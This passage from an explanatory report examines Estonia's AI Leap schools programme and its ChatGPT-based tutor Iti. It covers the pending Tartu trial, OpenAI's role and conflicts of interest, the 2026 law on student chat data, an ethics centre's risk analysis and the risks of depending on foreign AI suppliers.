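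Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI had published no results on learning by early December 2026. In spring, GovInsider and Apolitical expected findings later in the year. TI-Hüpe plans interim results and a second cycle of the study for the 2026/27 school year, and full impact results for 2027/28, according to its slides. A 12-month trial that began when students got access would run into early 2027. Tartu researchers described the study at an OpenAI meeting in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* reports no findings from it and calls research on AI and learning "early and mixed".

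Laura Kalda, the foundation's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme would not approach primary pupils before an impact study, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

Trials reported elsewhere in 2026 show that results depend heavily on how students use a tutor. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that a similar guided mode in Google's Gemini raised maths scores by 0.258 standard deviations in eight weeks among 1,763 students. Teachers there designed the lessons and led the classes, and 69% of students met the targets for use. Students who were already strong in maths gained most, as Saar fears will happen in Estonia. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode, which also works through system instructions, on more than 300 college students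 preparing for exams. In microeconomics they scored about 15% higher than students who used web searches and videos, but in neuroscience OpenAI could not detect a difference between the groups. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* and its newsletter describe a third trial, at Bocconi University, in which ChatGPT improved the quality of an assignment and training in reasoning made the work more original. However, better work done with AI does not show how much students learned. Estonia leaves the use of Iti to individual teachers and students, so the large gain from planned lessons in Sierra Leone is a poor guide to what Estonia's own trial will find.

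### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI supplies the product, helped develop the measures and is a partner in the trial. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because its Education for Countries programme offers ChatGPT Edu to other governments and uses the same measurement suite. The SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* says that findings from OpenAI's wider research network are meant to inform the company's products.

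Randomisation protects the trial from some kinds of bias, but a supplier could still influence which outcomes the researchers measure, what they compare Iti with and which results they emphasise. There is some reason to trust OpenAI, which has committed to sharing the Estonian findings publicly and published the weak neuroscience result from its own trial. Its November 2026 report *Responsible AI in Education*, which it introduced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, includes Iti's satisfaction and net promoter scores. Researchers would struggle to study the conversations of thousands of students without the company's cooperation.

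The University of Tartu is not a fully independent evaluator either. Its researchers helped write the application's instructions, and Aru's team oversees the project and evaluates it. They know the tool better than outsiders would, but they have a stake in its success. It would help to publish the planned comparisons and main outcome measures before the results, and to let researchers who had no part in the design analyse the data.

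According to Park, OpenAI's own report recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. Public accounts of the Estonian trial do not give the terms on which Tartu and Stanford may publish, so it is unclear whether the trial meets that standard.

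## Student data, the law and dependence on foreign suppliers

Estonian schools had no clear legal basis for processing students' personal data in an AI tool, so students did not get the application in September 2025. ERR News reported that the rules for protecting minors' data were not ready and that the education ministry was drafting a provision for the Basic Schools and Upper Secondary Schools Act. The provision took effect on 8 January 2026, and students got the application later that month.

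### Why schools needed a new law

A school that opens chatbot accounts for its students processes their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows this as part of the school's public task of educating them, but a law must set out the purpose and the kinds of data. Estonia's constitution also requires a law for any interference with privacy. The existing act listed the records schools had to keep, such as class registers, and let the minister decide what went into them. Chatbot conversations did not fit any of these records. The Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's supervisory authority, pointed out the gap, according to the explanatory memorandum from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025).

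The GDPR had applied since 2018, so the gap already existed in February 2025, when the ministry chose its start date. In May the government sent parliament a bill amending the act, but the bill dealt with teachers' careers and the evaluation of school heads. Parliament's culture committee first discussed the ministry's AI proposal on 16 September, two weeks after students were due to start. The committee also considered covering school email accounts and learning information systems, but decided these needed longer preparation. Parliament adopted the bill on 17 December.

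The small trial of the application in autumn 2025 ended before the provision took effect. Accounts of that trial do not give its legal basis, which may have been consent.

### What the amendment permits

The new section, § 20¹ of Riigikogu's *Põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseadus* (2010), lets schools process three kinds of student data when they use AI applications in teaching:

- general data, such as name, personal identification code and contact details
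- whatever the student enters in order to follow the curriculum
- anything else the student enters.

The second and third kinds may include sensitive data, such as health data. The memorandum gives the example of a student who must analyse their own height and weight for a lesson and chooses to use a chatbot. The inspectorate at first held that schools must not collect such data. A week later its lawyer, Irina Meldjuk, told the committee that officials had agreed to let schools collect it for teaching, according to the minutes (Riigikogu, 2025). The third kind is included because a school cannot stop students from typing personal matters into a chatbot.

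Schools may keep the data for at most three months after a student leaves. Students must be able to delete anything they entered that was not for schoolwork, and the application must not let school staff see it. If the application cannot separate schoolwork from the rest, students must be able to delete everything they entered, and staff must not see any of it. The memorandum gives chatbots as an example of such an application. The minister can add safeguards, but only parliament can relax the rules.

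The section also applies to basic schools, so they lack access because the foundation chose not to provide it, not because the law prevents it. Vocational schools joined AI Leap in September 2026, but they have their own act, and the memorandum describes no equivalent provision for them.

### Schools answer for data they cannot see

Under data protection law, the school is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. The application's provider is usually the processor, which handles the data on the school's behalf. Kristel Niidas, a data protection adviser at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, told the committee that a provider could also be a controller, depending on how its application works.

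As data controller, the school must sign a data processing contract, set its own retention period within the legal maximum and prevent unauthorised access. State and municipal schools must also follow the national information security standard. Schools may not let AI alone decide a student's grade unless a specific law allows it. *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös* (2026), September guidance from the inspectorate, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, adds that schools need to understand what an application collects automatically, such as IP addresses and usage statistics, so that they can explain it to students and parents.

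In AI Leap, each school signs a contract with the foundation, and the foundation has a contract with OpenAI. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher who sat on the committee, asked whether schools or lawmakers could find out what the foundation and OpenAI had agreed. Niidas replied that the contract was not public because the foundation is a private legal body. The GDPR requires the foundation to pass on its data protection duties to OpenAI, but a school that cannot read the OpenAI contract has to trust that the foundation did so. The state pays half of the foundation's budget, which makes the secrecy hard to justify.

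### The safeguards and who vouches for them

The programme has described four protections for students, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The programme promised students in the autumn trial that nobody would train AI models on their conversations. The act does not mention training, but according to the Riigikogu memorandum, a ban follows from the rule that schools may use the data only for teaching. Schools must take account of the ban in their contracts. The contract with OpenAI could confirm the promise, but outsiders cannot read it.

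The main source on where the data are stored is Visak, who told GovInsider that all data movements stay within Europe. The act does not specify a storage location. Mirjam Reinthal, a lawyer at the education ministry, told the committee that the contract specifies where the data are kept and that schools must make sure the location meets the legal requirements.

Visak also said that a new law treats students' chats as private correspondence, which teachers cannot read without the student's explicit consent. The act does not use the term "private correspondence" or make an exception for consent. Its rule for chatbots is stricter than he described, because the application must not give staff access at all. A student can still show a teacher a conversation, which may be what he meant by consent.

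The last protection is for the application to refer students in trouble to Estonian services, but in spring 2026 this was still a request to the suppliers. Visak described it as something "we're pushing our partners to really think about". He gave the example of a chatbot that advises a student to call 911, when Estonia's emergency number is 112, and said he wanted it to suggest local youth services as well.

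### What privacy costs

Visak observed that students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal topics. A student might therefore tell Iti about self-harm or violence at home, and nobody at school would find out.

According to the Riigikogu minutes, Sutrop raised this problem in the committee. She argued that mental health affects how well students learn, and that teachers sometimes need access to the data, for instance to involve a family doctor. Reinthal answered that the ministry had deliberately taken a conservative approach and limited the provision to teaching. She saw no general need for school psychologists to have access. Henrik Trasberg, then an adviser at the justice ministry, wanted schools to be able to see student data in some cases.

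The final rule was stricter than the draft they were discussing. In September, Niidas said a minister might later limit schools' access, but by December the bill banned it. There is a good argument for the ban, since students who expected a teacher to read their chats would probably keep quiet about serious problems or take them to an ordinary chatbot. But the ban also means that a student's safety may depend on how well the model responds, so finishing the work on local referrals is more urgent.

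Privacy also complicates research. The University of Tartu's trial uses students' chat logs, and Visak told GovInsider that there was a "bigger philosophical debate" over whether this is ethical. According to the memorandum, the GDPR treats research as compatible with the data's original purpose. Reinthal saw no legal obstacle to using anonymised data, but Trasberg warned that contracts and the platforms' own restrictions could still hinder it.

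Anonymising a diary is difficult, however, because students may name friends, parents and teachers in it. Students also have the right to delete conversations, and if they mostly delete those that went badly, the remaining logs will make the application look better than it was. Schools must erase graduates' data within three months, so researchers who want to follow students for longer need a separate copy and a legal basis for keeping it. The trial's standardised tests depend less on the logs, which is another reason to give the tests more weight.

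The committee faced a similar choice over profiling, which means using data to assess or predict things about a person. An early draft banned it, but officials dropped the ban because it would have prevented personalised teaching. Sutrop worried that schools could stigmatise students by using profiles to sort them into classes or groups.

Students had little say in these decisions. The memorandum lists officials, the inspectorate, the foundation and an association of educational technology companies among the participants in the sessions on AI and data, but no student or parent organisation. The national union of student councils had, however, commented on the bill as a whole. Students often have little say in AI policy. Siibak and Männiste (2026), writing in parliament's journal, cite a review of 30 AI frameworks published by global organisations between 2018 and 2023, of which only 13 mentioned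 children's rights.

### The ethics centre's risk analysis

The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to analyse the risks of the application and the wider programme. The work ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026, and the foundation announced the results on 17 September. Students also got the application in January, so the analysis could influence later changes but not the decision to launch.

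Sutrop, who heads the centre, led the work with Katrin Laas-Mikko, an AI ethics specialist. The other authors were Dan Bogdanov and Liina Kamm of the Estonian technology company Cybernetica; Trasberg, who had moved to the European Commission's AI Office; and Andra Siibak, a professor of media studies at Tartu. The team studied documents and interviewed key people in the programme. For each risk, they assessed the causes and consequences and set out existing and additional measures, along with who should carry them out.

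AI Leap describes the analysis as independent. Outside experts helped write it and it covers awkward subjects, but the foundation paid for it and the university helped design the application. Sutrop and Trasberg had also helped shape the data provision, so they were partly assessing the effects of their own work.

The analysis identifies 12 risks in three groups.

| Group | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
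| Educational | The programme gives too little support to the agreed goals of Estonian education. |
| | Grades become less reliable and honest learning suffers. |
| | The relationship between teacher and student weakens. |
| | Teachers feel overworked and tired of change. |
| | Schools lack the means to meet their legal duties and protect students' and teachers' rights. |
| Societal | The application draws too little on Estonian culture, language and teaching materials. |
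| | It passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. |
| | Students treat AI as human and withdraw from other people. |
| Technology and governance | Outsiders get hold of data, or someone misuses them. |
| | A supplier raises its prices and the state budget cannot easily bear the cost. |
| | The service fails and disrupts education. |
| | A system built in Estonia turns out worse or less secure than a foreign one. |

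These are scenarios, and AI Leap stresses that the harms may not happen. The risk to schools' legal position is already partly evident, because schools are responsible for chats they cannot see, under a supplier contract that is not public.

The paper concludes that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. It recommends judging the application by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professional work. High use alone would not meet that standard. It also recommends regularly reassessing the risks and the programme's effects, including those on equality and the Estonian language.

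The foundation's press release, published in Õpetajate Leht as *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), lists the existing measures: the application's teaching design, support for teachers, and tests of language models with the Institute of the Estonian Language. These address the educational and cultural risks, but none deals with price rises, service failures or data breaches.

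### What dependence on suppliers could mean

Riin Saadjärv, who heads the ministry's work on educational technology, is among the critics of this dependence. In *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (Kikkas and Saadjärv, 2026), a chapter in Estonia's Human Development Report, she and Kaido Kikkas warn about vendor lock-in, in which the cost of changing supplier makes it hard for a customer to leave. They see the same problem in ChatGPT as in earlier cloud services from Google and Microsoft.

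Schools already depended on Google and Microsoft. In a 2024 survey of school educational technologists, 62% of respondents worked in schools that used Google for Education, while state upper secondary schools had moved towards Microsoft 365. Gemini therefore gives many schools a second AI supplier, but one they already rely on.

A supplier can raise its prices once a customer would find it hard to leave. An increase of 10 euros per student per year would add 200,000 euros to the annual cost for 20,000 students, and 580,000 euros for the 58,000 the programme plans to reach. The contract with OpenAI is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the present price will last.

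Estonia has some ability to change AI suppliers, because the developers could adapt Iti's system instructions to another model. They would then have to retest Iti's teaching behaviour and sign new contracts. Changing suppliers during the Tartu trial would also be awkward, because students take the trial's standardised tests through ChatGPT.

Schools could also lose access to the service, even if the price is low. Kikkas and Saadjärv recall an error at one of Microsoft's partner companies that caused disruptions around the world. They argue that it hit Estonia harder because the country relied so heavily on Microsoft software. A teacher can continue a lesson without ChatGPT if it stops working for an hour, but a longer failure would do more damage in schools that had rebuilt homework and assessment around it.

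A foreign company also partly controls the values that the AI expresses. Estonians write the instructions, but OpenAI trains the underlying model and can release a new version that handles a contested subject differently. Continuous tests can catch some of these changes, but only if the testers think to ask about the subject.

The quality of the model's Estonian matters especially because Iti replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Estonian has about a million speakers, and foreign developers may not take enough account of the curriculum or Estonian teaching materials. The Institute of the Estonian Language has begun testing models on language, culture and safety, and the foundation plans to extend the tests to school subjects, according to slides by Visak (2026). The foundation could use the results to compare models and show suppliers the faults in theirs, though the suppliers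 would still decide whether to fix them.

They have had good commercial reasons to do so, at least when they faced competition. Kikkas and Saadjärv write that Microsoft Office had no Estonian version for years, until the free OpenOffice.org became a strong alternative. Estonia can also help by supplying language data, but this is contentious. In early 2025, Estonians debated whether to let Meta train its models on the national collection of Estonian texts.

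Suppliers also have an interest in students as future customers. Kikkas and Saadjärv describe education discounts as a way to get so many people using a product that alternatives become too costly. They want schools to teach skills that transfer between products. Many Estonian students used ChatGPT before AI Leap began, while teachers were slower to take up AI, so the programme may change teachers' habits more. Teachers may then pass on their product preferences to each new class.

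### Two suppliers, a European model or an Estonian one

The programme's main response to dependence on foreign suppliers is to use more than one. This works better for teachers, who can use both ChatGPT and Gemini, than for students, whose application runs on ChatGPT Edu. A working student version on Gemini would give the foundation more bargaining power on price and a backup during outages. It would do less to limit the influence of foreign values, since OpenAI and Google are both American.

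The ministry is also open to using a European model if one meets its needs. A European supplier would be subject to EU law in its home market, but Estonia would still be a small foreign customer with little influence over the supplier's prices or how well its model handles Estonian.

Kikkas and Saadjärv would go further and use more domestic services. They give the example of the University of Pretoria in South Africa, which replaced the costly design program AutoCAD with a free, open-source alternative. This shows that an institution can stop relying on a dominant supplier, but a chatbot for tens of thousands of students is harder to replace because someone has to run the computers, keep the model up to date and defend the system against attacks.

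The ethics centre warns that a system built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure could be lower in quality and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service. Lower quality would push students back to ordinary chatbots. Weaker security could be the more serious problem, because the system would hold the diary-like conversations that the 2025 amendment keeps from teachers.
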